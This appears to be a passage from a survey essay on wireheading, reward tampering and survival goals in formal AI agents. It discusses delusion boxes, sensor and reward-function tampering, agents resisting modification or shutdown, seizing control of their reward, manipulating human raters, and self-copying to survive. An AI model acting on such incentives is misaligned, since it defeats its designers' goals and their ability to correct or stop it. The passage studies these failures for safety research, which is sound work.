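The code has the index $t-1$ because the reward depends on the program that chose the preceding action. Apart from this one-step shift, the condition on the right is the survival agent's utility function. Over the next 100 steps, for example, the reward-seeking agent's total is the number of steps on which its code survives. The agent no longer pursues the task its designer meant to reward, and tries to stop anything from overwriting its code.

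The two agents are "equivalent" in their behaviour towards threats, but not in which plans are best for them. A plan that is best for the reward-seeking agent is also best for the survival agent, but the reverse need not hold. For example, protecting its code and leaving the box alone would be optimal for the survival agent but not for the reward-seeking agent.

Ring and Orseau argue that the result applies more generally, and that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box can "under reasonable circumstances" behave precisely like survival agents. They assume, without proof, that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. How far the result extends seems to depend on what happens to the false reward after the agent is replaced. The simpleton switches it off. If the box instead kept running the agent's last program, the reward would stay at 1 after the replacement.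 The agent scores the future with its present utility function, which depends only on the reward, so it would have no reason to resist being replaced.

In practice the first case seems more likely when people replace the agent, since anyone who shut down a wireheaded machine would probably repair its reward signal too. But the example shows that the deluded agent values survival only because it keeps the false signal going. A machine that could make the signal permanent might not protect itself.

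The other two kinds of agent face a harder choice, because using the box means covering up the observations that would warn them of danger. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a state in which it will be safe for long enough to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might get there by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may also pursue its goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it. The prediction-seeking agent must learn about the world to live longer, but every new observation may bring a prediction error. Ring and Orseau still think that this agent may find the box "quite appealing".

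### Immunity to the box and the loss of every other goal

These arguments support the 2010 commenter in one respect. False observations can satisfy an agent that wants reward, an observed goal or correct predictions, but they cannot satisfy an agent that wants to keep its code intact.

They also make the immunity look less valuable. Ring and Orseau call the agents that succumb to the box "mere survival agents", meaning that they have lost their original purpose and only try to avoid being modified. An agent built only to survive avoids this decline because it has no other purpose to lose. But it would be no more help to a designer who wanted to cure diseases than a reward-seeking agent that has taken over its own reward signal, and both may resist correction.

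Statement 6 shows that a survival agent and a deluded agent can act alike, but it does not follow that the survival agent is wireheaded. Two people may both save money, one because they enjoy having it and the other to pay for a drug. The survival agent wants its code intact, and its belief that the code is intact can be true. The deluded agent protects the same code to keep receiving a false report of success. Statement 6 leaves open what a designer should think of an agent that wants survival for its own sake.

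### What the immunity depends on

The survival agent's immunity to the delusion box depends heavily on how the agent's code is reported in Ring and Orseau's model. Everything the agent sees through $o''_t$ passes through the box, but $c_t$, the code that actually runs, does not. The agent's utility depends only on $c_t$, so the box cannot falsify the information that determines it.

If the agent had to check its code in a more ordinary way, it could use a checksum, a short number computed from a file that almost always changes when the file does. If the checksum were part of $o''_t$ and utility were 1 whenever it had the right value, the agent could program the box to show that value every time. It would then be a reward-seeking agent with the checksum as its reward. If it expected its code to stay intact on 90% of steps without the box, it would use the box once it was about 91% sure that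 the box existed. It might still protect its code afterwards to keep the false checksum going, but this would be the deluded form of survival from Statement 6.

Conversely, an agent that wanted to win at chess could be as immune to the delusion box as the survival agent if the model included the real position on a chessboard outside the box, as it does the code. The comparison between the survival agent and the goal-seeking agent is therefore uneven. Hibbard's answer to the box is model-based utility, which lets other goals refer to facts as well.

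A survival agent's decisions depend on whether its code will be intact later, and the file that holds the code is as much a part of the world as a chessboard is. This weakens a reply that a defender of the survival goal could make, that the difference is natural because the running code is closer to an agent than any chessboard is.

Orseau and Ring's sequel, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes the external computer, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's computations. One example is a survival agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. The agent begins as a block of cells, part of which is a pattern they call its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside the block and destroy the heart, so the best starting arrangement is the one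 whose heart is expected to last longest.

Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not represent this utility function. The function is part of the mathematical definition of the best arrangement, and someone outside the grid could apply it directly to the cells. Such an agent cannot wirehead because the grid contains no score to tamper with. This is perhaps the purest version of the 2010 idea, but it requires someone outside the grid to find the right arrangement. A machine that had to choose its own actions by estimating the state of its heart would need an internal indicator of that state, and the indicator could be wrong.

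The 2011 model also assumes that the agent chooses its actions from a complete and accurate record of its history, even though its code is open to attack. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, dropped this assumption and let the environment alter the agent's memory. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it appears difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. A false memory would not in itself lower the 2011 survival agent's utility, which depends only on its code. But the agent would plan its defence from a false record and might fail to avoid a danger it had once known about.

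### Knowledge as a rival goal

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to implementing artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They do not recommend survival as a goal, and their seventh statement is that even a mortal knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent.

Ring and Orseau clarify the argument with a related agent that gains a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If this agent is modified, it receives only a predictable 0 from then on, so it must stay intact to gain any more utility. Staying intact is not enough, though, because an agent that locked itself in a vault might survive for a very long time and learn almost nothing. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore protects itself as a means to an end, and still has to investigate the world. Ring and Orseau expect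 the threat of death to make it only "somewhat more timorous".

Knowledge, like survival, is a goal an agent can pursue without anyone handing out rewards. Orseau (2011) emphasised in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that AIXI needs some kind of teacher to define its tasks through rewards, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent sets out to explore its world completely. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions (the rules that weight future utility), the knowledge-seeking agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. AIXI can settle into worse behaviour because it stops exploring. The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to explore, so it doesn't have to choose between exploring and exploiting what it has already found.

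However, Orseau later acknowledged that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments, where every surprise gives the agent information about which world it is in. In a random environment, it could mistake noise for information, so a source of static could take the place of a delusion box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

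The remedy was to measure knowledge differently. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, an *entropy-seeking* agent maximises how unpredictable its observations are, while an *information-seeking* agent maximises how much it expects its observations to change its beliefs about the world. Suppose a lever switches on a lamp that is either always red or always green, and both agents initially think the two colours equally likely. The first pull gives each agent one bit, and later pulls give nothing because the colour is now known. A screen that shows a random 0 or 1 at each step gives the entropy-seeking agent one bit per step for as long as it watches, but gives the information-seeking agent nothing, because the digits don't change its beliefs about how the world works.

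In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an information-seeking agent for random environments and proved that it does not treat noise as information. The agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which the survival agent of Statement 5 may never do. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, so it shows some of a survival agent's caution without having survival as its goal.

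Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking, though he was not completely sure. False observations do not satisfy the survival agent either, but only because the model reports the agent's code outside the box. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such separate channel, and it still prefers to leave the box alone even though all its observations of the world can pass through it.

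Knowledge is therefore a stronger candidate than survival for a simple goal that resists wireheading, at least in these models. However, it is no more closely tied to what people want. Ring and Orseau say that the knowledge-seeking agent behaves "in accordance with its design", but it is designed only to seek knowledge. Such an agent might learn a great deal by taking apart a power station, and its utility function would include no penalty for the blackout.

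## The view that wireheading depends on how utility is evaluated, not on the goal

Ring and Orseau's survival agent had no reason to use the delusion box because its utility depended on its actual code, which the box could not falsify. Hibbard argued more generally that agents delude themselves when their utility is a function of what they observe, but have no reason to do so when it is a function of what they believe about the world. If he is right, a survival goal is not enough to prevent self-delusion, and agents with other goals, such as winning at chess, can also avoid it.

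### Hibbard's two steps

To infer its model of the environment, Hibbard's agent searches for the program that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce that history, and $2^{-|q|}$ favours short programs, as it does for AIXI. The chosen program has internal variables, and the agent may never observe some of them. To compute utility from this model, the agent averages over the values that these variables might have had:

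$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

where $z$ is one possible history of the internal variables. Observations still matter, but mainly as evidence about $z$.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable with two values, such as a lamp that is on or off. The lamp stays in one state for four steps, and then a coin toss decides its next state. The agent watches the lamp through a camera, but it can also make the camera show any image. It gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the lamp's next state.

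An agent that watches the lamp is certain of its guess on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it takes over the camera, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it leaves the camera alone. Hibbard does not work out the version where utility depends on perception, but it follows from the same set-up. If utility were 1 whenever the guess matched the picture, the agent would take over the camera, because it could then make the picture match every guess and average 1.

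The agent learns to distinguish the lamp from the picture during a training period. When it falsifies the picture for a step or two and then stops, the picture returns to its earlier value. Something other than the picture must have stored that value, so the agent's model must include a separate variable for the lamp. The designer defines utility in terms of "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to the lamp.

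Hibbard supports his claim with two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs its observations so, like the survival agent, it would lose nothing by falsifying them.

### Utility functions that refer to the sensor

Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. They divide each state of the world into an *inner state* $\check{s}$, which includes things like the position on the chessboard, and a *self-delusion* $d_s$, the function that converts the true reward into the reward the agent sees. Their Theorem 22 applies to utility functions that depend only on the inner state. For these, the value of an action $a$ is

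$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check{s}}B(\check{s}\mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

where $B(\check{s}\mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to inner state $\check{s}$. The proof takes one step. Two states with the same chessboard and different sensors have the same utility, so one can add their probabilities together, and the sensor drops out of the sum. An action that changes only the sensor therefore gains the agent nothing.

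The theorem depends entirely on the condition that utility ignores the sensor. In their Example 23, Everitt and Hutter give a utility function over states that fails this condition:

$$u^{\text{RL}}(s)=d_s\big(u'(s)\big)$$

Here $u'(s)$ is the true reward and $d_s$ is the function the sensor applies to it. The sensor is part of the world, so this utility is a valid function of the world's state, but its value is the sensor's report. The agent gets the most utility in a state where the sensor always reports 1. It could have a perfect model, know that the report was false, and still prefer that state. Computing utility from a model is therefore not enough to prevent wireheading.

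A utility function that depends only slightly on the sensor is less dangerous. Everitt and Hutter show that if tampering can change the utility of any state by at most $\epsilon$, it can change the value of an action by at most $\epsilon$. Tampering can therefore reverse the agent's choice only between actions whose values without tampering are within $2\epsilon$ of each other.

### Refuelling or rewriting the gauge

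The same distinction applies to survival. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A robot is low on power, its only goal is to keep running, and it has time for one action. It knows that its power gauge, if left alone, reads "running" exactly when the robot is running. It also knows that if it refuels, it has a 0.95 chance of still running at the next step. It could instead rewrite the gauge to always read "running", even after the robot has stopped, but it knows that its real chance of still running would then be only 0.3.

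Its choice depends on how the designer has defined utility:

| Utility is 1 if, at the next step, | Refuel | Rewrite the gauge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gauge reads "running" | 0.95 | 1 | Rewrite |
| the process is running, according to the robot's model | 0.95 | 0.3 | Refuel |
| the robot receives any percept at all | 0.95 | 0.3 | Refuel |

The robot that values the gauge reading wireheads on survival, and would do so even if rewriting the gauge were certain to kill it, because the reading still counts after the robot is dead. Its utility function, like the one in Everitt and Hutter's Example 23, refers to a real part of the world, but the wrong part. The robot that values its modelled process satisfies the condition of Theorem 22 and refuels. The robot that values receiving any percept at all is the agent from the formal version of the 2010 proposal. It refuels because a stopped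 robot receives no percepts, whatever the gauge reads.

A defender of the 2010 proposal could object that a robot whose goal is a certain gauge reading doesn't really have survival as its goal. That seems right, but the same defence works for every other goal. A chess program that rewrites its sensor doesn't really have winning as its goal either. In both cases the designer specified a different goal from the one they intended.

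The result in the first row also depends on counting a "running" reading when the robot is no longer there to receive it. If such readings don't count, rewriting the gauge is worth 0.3, and the robot refuels even though its utility still depends on what the gauge shows. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats honest work assumes that tampering earns the full reward in every state, which is false if a dead agent earns nothing.

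But the risk of death deters the robot only from tampering that endangers it. Suppose a faulty gauge reads "running" on only 80% of the steps when the robot is running. Refuelling alone is then worth $0.95\times0.8=0.76$. If the robot had time to refuel and then rewrite the gauge, it could raise this to 0.95 without improving its chances of survival. The risk of death would also deter a chess program from tampering if its rewards stopped when its battery died, so this protection does not come from having survival as the goal.

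### Rewriting the goal

An agent can also rewrite its utility function instead of tampering with its evidence. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter reached their condition for harmless self-modification by comparing three kinds of agent. Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

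Suppose honest play earns 0.6 per move and each further move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. These numbers are again invented. Honest play is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. What the agent thinks of the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. After the command every step scores 1, for a total of 10, so it submits the command.
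- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. Both options seem to be worth 6, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current function, but it foresees that its altered self will have no reason to play well. If its altered self would earn 0.1 per move, submitting the command is worth 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 for all later ones, or 1.5 in total. It refuses.

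These results hold whatever the original goal was. A hedonistic survival agent that expected a utility of 0.95 per step would exchange its goal for a constant utility of 1 as readily as the chess program would, and might then stop caring whether it survived. Conversely, according to the self-modification paper, a hedonistic agent with some other goal may end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards.

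Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a more direct defence, because its utility falls to 0 if its code changes at all. Everitt and his co-authors consider penalising self-modification and find it unnecessary, since realistic evaluation already protects the goal. Penalising every change would also rule out harmless ones, such as making the program faster. Their theorem assumes that utility does not depend on the modifications themselves, so it does not strictly cover Ring and Orseau's agent. It does cover a chess program, which can keep its goal intact without making survival the goal.

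The theorem does not cover tampering with percepts. A realistic chess program will not rewrite its utility function, but if that function returns the latest reward, the program may still hack the chessboard software to send it a high reward. Similarly, a robot that valued its gauge reading could refuse every change to its goal and still tamper with the gauge.

### Tampering with the reward function or its input

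Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed both problems together. An agent may tamper with the program that computes its reward, or with the information that this program receives. To discourage the former, the designer can have the agent score the whole future with the reward function it has now. In symbols, an agent deciding at time $k$ replaces the sum on the left with the one on the right:

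$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $m$ is the final step, and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at time $t$.

In the paper's grid-world example, the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent change the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward-seeking agent sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects everything. A realistic agent avoids the user and the squares, so the mistake stays in place and it goes on collecting rocks. By the paper's definition this is still tampering, even though the agent never changes the settings, because the designer had assumed that it would not avoid the user.

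Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions, even though the function may change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. It closely resembles the ignorant agent, whose indifference to changes in itself helps when it is being corrected but hurts when the changes are accidental.

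These results require the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A survival goal seems especially exposed to this problem, though Everitt and colleagues do not discuss survival here. If operators switched off any program that put its own survival first, an agent that judged the future by its current goal of survival would have a reason to give up that goal, because it could run longer without it.

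To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea and compute reward from the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of what it has learned. They conclude that this works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. For example, one model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. If the two states were "running" and "stopped", a survival agent could start trying to stop itself after a routine update. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has achieved the goal, or its beliefs cannot represent whether it has.

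Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper when the reward function has its own sensor, which the agent does not need for planning. For example, a robot could falsify the readings of a monitor used only to calculate its reward and still use its power gauge to decide when to refuel.

### A test with learning agents

All of these arguments concern idealised agents. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested the principle on ordinary reinforcement learners. Its method treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. It trains one copy of the agent with the experience and another without it, then scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and future value. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least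 as high as the other.

In one task the agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gave a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner kept triggering the bonus and moved the box down. The filtered learner rejected the experiences that would have taught it to do the same. In another version, collecting the bonus did not interfere with moving the box up, and the filtered learner accepted all its experiences. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each, the ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward, while the filtered learners ended up performing about as well as learners trained on the true reward.

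This is good evidence that the way an agent evaluates changes can prevent some failures without a special goal. The agents had everyday tasks, such as watering tomatoes, and none had survival as its goal. But the method needs initial data without reward hacking, so that the agent can learn what normal success looks like. For the grid worlds, the researchers got this data by removing the opportunity to cheat.

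The tomato task is the closest to a delusion box, since stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. For this task, Opryshko and colleagues supplied a world model free of the delusion. The task therefore tests whether an agent with a sound model will use it to reject tampering, not whether an agent can learn such a model while its senses are open to tampering. Their guarantee also depends on accurate estimates. If the agent's estimates of true performance are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the filter rejects any experience that would reduce true performance by more than $2\epsilon$, but nothing ensures that $\epsilon$ is small.

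### A wrong model

The robot that values its modelled process refuelled because it knew that rewriting the gauge would not keep it running. A real robot would have to learn this. Suppose its gauge and its power have always risen and fallen together, and it gives probability $w$ to the false theory that setting the gauge to "running" ensures a 0.99 chance of survival. It will rewrite the gauge if

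$$0.99\,w+0.3\,(1-w)>0.95,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad w>\frac{0.65}{0.69}\approx0.94$$

The robot would be mistaken about how to survive. It would need a better model, because better evaluation of its goal would not correct the mistake.

A survival goal makes this kind of mistake harder to correct. Hibbard's agent could falsify its camera for a moment and then see that the lamp had not changed. A chess program that mistakenly expected to win by altering its display could lose the game and learn from it. But if the robot tested its theory by rewriting the gauge when it was low on power, it would have a 70% chance of never learning the result. If it survived, the result would seem to confirm the theory, because survival was much more likely if the theory was true.

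The robot could find a safer test. With a full battery, it could set the gauge to "stopped" and notice that it was still running. But it would have to think of this before it was in danger, and not every false belief about survival can be tested so safely.

### Attaching utility to the right part of the model

Picking out "my process" is difficult even in a perfect model. The model contains both the gauge and the process, and the utility function must refer to the process. Hibbard admits that a designer's description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking for a match. The description could also match more than one thing. For example, "whatever shows that the robot is running" fits the gauge at least as well as the process, and a robot that settled on the gauge would make the choice in the first row of the table.

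A designer who cannot write a suitable description might let the agent learn its goal from feedback, but the agent could then tamper with that feedback. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent is unsure what its designer wants. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it at 1. Both score a neutral result at 0. Under the agent's current beliefs, losing is worth −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral result. But if it loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, it will treat the reading as proof that losing was good, so its decision rule values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by allowing an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see afterward agree with its current beliefs about the true utility function.

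Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the difficulty is general. If people send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward. Similarly, a robot whose engineers rewarded it for every hour it kept running might learn to value the reward rather than the running. A designer could avoid this by writing survival directly into the utility function, but the same is true of any other goal that can be written down directly.

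If human judgements define the goal, the agent can also tamper with the humans. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes giving a value of 0 to any action that makes people rate the same events more highly than they would have before the action. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that an agent trained this way would never alter human values, and suggests that designers may have to settle for statistical confidence. A survival goal avoids this problem because it needs no human judges, but a goal of collecting diamonds has the same advantage.

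## The difficulty of defining “me”, “running” and “surviving”

A designer who wants to attach utility to "my process" first has to define it. The commenter who proposed the survival goal in 2010 saw this as a matter of programming tricks, but one that seemed impossible to solve. Other people in the thread disagreed about which part was hard.

### Objections from the 2010 thread

One commenter raised an objection about the word "running". A program runs somewhere in the world, so a utility function that rewards running needs an *ontology*, an account of what kinds of things the world contains. The commenter thought no ontology could capture the world exactly, so some uncertainty about what the goal refers to would always remain.

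Demski and Garrabrant use the term *ontological crisis* for when an agent discovers that its goal uses concepts that do not match the real world. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep its process running on the computer where it started. It learns that this computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that data-centre operators have paused, copied and moved between physical machines dozens of times. The agent now has a better model of the world, but it can't determine from that model whether it has survived.

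The same commenter pointed out that even a clear definition of "running" would leave trade-offs unresolved. The agent might want a fair chance of survival in most of the worlds it considers possible, or a high chance in at least one of them. Suppose it considers ten worlds equally likely. One plan gives it a 50% chance of survival in each, while another guarantees survival in one world and death in the other nine. The second plan gives it only a 10% chance overall, but an agent that wanted a high chance in at least one world would prefer it.

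The commenter suspected that a survival goal would be harder to specify than a goal of serving human values. Human values already exist in people, so a designer might be able to copy them, but the designer would have to write the survival goal from scratch. The human desire to stay alive gives little guidance as a model, because it evolved in creatures that, unlike programs, nobody could pause or duplicate.

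A different commenter said that an agent's "me" is its model of itself, which is fairly complicated and something an agent need not have. A chess program can choose good moves without representing the computer it runs on. Defining "me" as whatever the self-model describes would also create a loophole, because the agent could make "me" nearly indestructible by changing its self-model to describe a rock on the Moon. An agent that judged the future by its present self-model would have no reason to do this, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has no reason to rewrite its goal.

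### Toy worlds and indirect self-reference

The original commenter replied that an answer in some simple computational world would be enough for now, and another participant agreed that a formal world made the problem much easier. Orseau and Ring's grid of cells supports this. Their agent is alive as long as its "heart" keeps a certain pattern, which is an unambiguous definition.

A more ambitious reply was that self-reference is not the hard part even in a richer world. A programmer could put a model of a world that contains programs inside a program, then add a few variables that represent this program's own properties. Some programs could even preserve themselves without a self-model. For example, a program could try to be the biggest user of its computer's resources by checking its rank and increasing its demands whenever it was not first. A video-game character that fights for its life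 is another example.

According to this commenter, the hard part is general reasoning, such as working out how to stop someone from switching off a mainframe. An AI that could solve such problems for another AI would be more than 99% of the way to solving them for itself.

The commenter was right that programs can refer to themselves. Demski and Garrabrant describe a short agent program and a short universe program that refer to each other through the technique used in quines. Their example also shows that an agent that can refer to itself may still choose badly. The agent can take $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It searches for a proof about what each choice would pay, and takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

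The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would guarantee its truth, then one can prove the statement. Take the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". An agent that found a proof of this would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof would therefore guarantee the statement's truth, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The agent eventually finds it and takes the $5. If the payments were years of running time instead of dollars, a survival agent built this way would choose five years over ten.

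An agent with any goal could make this mistake, so it is not specific to the goal of survival. An agent protecting another AI, for example, would also have to reason about its own possible actions and could go wrong in the same way.

The reply is weaker on whether moving a program to another platform would preserve its identity, which the commenter gave as an example of a hard reasoning problem. A more intelligent agent could find out whether the moved program worked and who might delete it, but not whether that program counted as the same agent if the goal left this open. Someone has to decide, and another participant in the thread called such choices "executive decisions". In the easy examples, other people have already made these decisions, as when a game's programmers decided that a character dies when its health reaches zero.

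### Candidate definitions

*Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent's utility could depend on its own percepts, as AIXI's does. The utility could depend on the world and include a detailed description of the agent from the start. Or it could depend on the world but change as the agent makes observations. Ring and Orseau's survival agent is an extreme case of the second design, because its description of itself is its complete code.

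Every definition below has appeared in the discussion so far, except the one based on being able to run. The other two columns give invented cases showing that each definition can be both too strict and too loose.

| The agent survives as long as | It "dies" although little is lost when | It "survives" although little is left when |
|---|---|---|
| its code is unchanged | a programmer fixes a bug | someone erases everything it has learned |
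| it is able to run, whatever has changed | a faulty update stops it from starting for an hour | small edits have replaced every line |
| its goal stays the same and its memories overlap with earlier ones | a fault erases its memories but leaves its skills | an idle program keeps the old files |
| some copy of it is running | every copy receives an upgrade | someone deletes this process but leaves another running |
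| it goes on receiving percepts | its sensors fail while it is still computing | a simple loop goes on reading a clock |

Requiring the agent's code to stay unchanged forbids self-improvement. The requirement's effect also depends on where the code ends and the data begins. A small, fixed program could carry out instructions from a separate file, so the agent's behaviour could change completely while its code stayed the same. The designer could close this loophole by requiring the file to stay unchanged too, but if the file also held what the agent had learned, learning anything new would count as dying.

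In another forum discussion, a participant objected that every self-modification replaces an agent with a different one, so "surviving" is not well defined. Treating sufficiently similar agents as the same agent only raises the question of how similar is sufficient. The participant imagined a program that lists all the agents similar enough to itself and turns into the next one on the list every 24 hours. By its own standard, the program would never have died, even after becoming every agent on the list.

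The person who had used the word replied that they meant only that the agent could still be executed, and that no program could compute such a list in general. Someone else pointed out that if the program ever recalculated its list from its current version, it would move through a much larger range of agents. Very small changes would be enough. A 1,000-line program that changes ten lines a day is 99% identical to the previous day's version, but after 100 days it may have none of its original lines.

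A commenter in the 2010 thread suggested preserving declarative memory (memory of facts and events). The agent would try to maintain a chain of systems with the same goal and overlapping memories. This is closer to how people usually think of a continuing person, and it allows repairs, new skills and a move to another machine. But the designer would need a measure of overlap, and the agent could satisfy that measure without preserving its memories. For example, if 90% of the stored data had to carry over from each system to the next, the agent could fill that 90% with meaningless padding and replace everything it remembered.

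### How an idle loop could satisfy the goal

A loose definition of running has a similar weakness. In an invented example, a machine has a battery that holds 100 watt-hours and cannot recharge. The full program, with its planner, memory and cameras, uses 50 watts, while a loop that only reads the clock once a second uses 0.5 watts. The designer counts the agent as running as long as the operating system lists its process and the process receives a percept every second.

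The full program would run for 2 hours, and the loop alone would run for 200. If nothing else threatened the machine, an agent maximising its running time would delete its planner and leave only the loop.

This would not be wireheading, because the agent has not tampered with any signal and the process does run for 200 hours. But the 2010 proposal was about the survival of a mind. The designer defined survival as "the process is running", which is a measurable proxy, even though the goal was supposed to make such a proxy unnecessary.

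The original commenter described a program that chooses actions that keep it running. A loop that only reads a clock seems not to qualify, but it would if the agent added one line that turns off the screen when the battery is low. If the designer instead required the process to pass a reasoning test every hour, the agent might store the answers or keep only the parts of itself that could pass.

In a more dangerous world, the agent would have a reason to keep its planner. If thieves might take the battery, anticipating them could be worth 50 watts. A survival agent would then keep as much of its mind as it needed to stay safe, which might be most of it. But its mind would be only a means to survival, and once the danger had passed, it could discard whatever it no longer needed.

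### Ten copies or one guarded process

People rarely have to ask which of several copies is really them, but programs can face this question routinely. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts the human self with the self of a chatbot based on a large language model. Within a single conversation, the chatbot's self is a transcript together with a program, so anyone with access to both can copy it, edit the copies or join parts of different selves. The paper points out that a system built like today's chatbots would not be integrated like Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, who knows how many conversations she is having at once.

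A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a survival goal. An agent can either spread ten copies of itself across ten poorly protected computers, where each copy has a 0.2 chance of surviving the year, or stay as one process on a guarded computer, with a 0.8 chance. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$.

| What the agent wants to preserve | Ten copies | One guarded process | Choice |
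|---|---|---|---|
| At least one copy | 0.89 | 0.8 | Ten copies |
| One particular process | 0.2 | 0.8 | One guarded process |
| As many copies as possible, on average | 2 | 0.8 | Ten copies |

The agent has the same beliefs in every row. Its choice depends only on what "me" means.

The advantage of ten copies in the first row is also fragile, because identical programs share their weaknesses. If one attack either killed all ten or spared them all, the chance that any survived would be only 0.2. Suppose there is a probability $c$ that their fates are linked in this way, and that they are otherwise independent. Spreading out is then better only if

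$$0.2\,c+0.89\,(1-c)>0.8,$$

which holds only if $c$ is below about 13%.

A utility function that contains a fixed description of the agent could not express the preference in the second row, because the description would fit all ten copies equally well. A utility function based on percepts could express it, because each copy receives only its own percepts. If the goal changes with observation, the copies start with the same goal, but each might come to care only about the process whose surroundings it observes, and the ten copies could then end up fighting one another for electricity.

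Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as if its decision also controls a second robot that runs the same code and has had the same experiences. They say the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". If ten copies each treated their decision as a decision for all ten, they might agree to share the electricity, even if each cared only about itself.

### Death as a missing percept

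Martin and colleagues define death as a missing percept, which avoids many of these choices because the designer does not need to describe the agent's code, memory or hardware. They call this *semimeasure-death*, after semimeasures, which assign probabilities that may add up to less than 1.

They compare it with a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can enter but never leave. For any environment, they construct a second version in which a special "death percept" is assigned the missing probability. Once this percept occurs, it repeats at every later step, always with a reward of 0.

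Martin and colleagues prove that every plan has the same value whether the agent represents death explicitly or just has probabilities that sum to less than 1. The two versions differ only in outcomes that include the death percept, and these outcomes add only zeros to the expected reward. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore behaves the same way in both.

This supports the 2010 proposal in one respect, because an agent can take death into account when planning without any concept of "me" or "dead" in its code. But in a physical machine, a cut camera cable could end the flow of percepts while the program was still running, and that would be death under the definition.

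The definition is also not tied to physical time. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, point out that when an agent and its environment take turns, the agent cannot tell whether a percept took a second or a billion years to arrive. A survival agent that only counted percepts would lose no utility by being frozen for a billion years, as long as someone restarted it. The designer must also decide whether a program counts as surviving while it is frozen.

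### How shifting the rewards reverses the goal

Adding a constant to every reward is normally harmless, but it can reverse whether an agent seeks or avoids death, because death has an implicit reward of 0.

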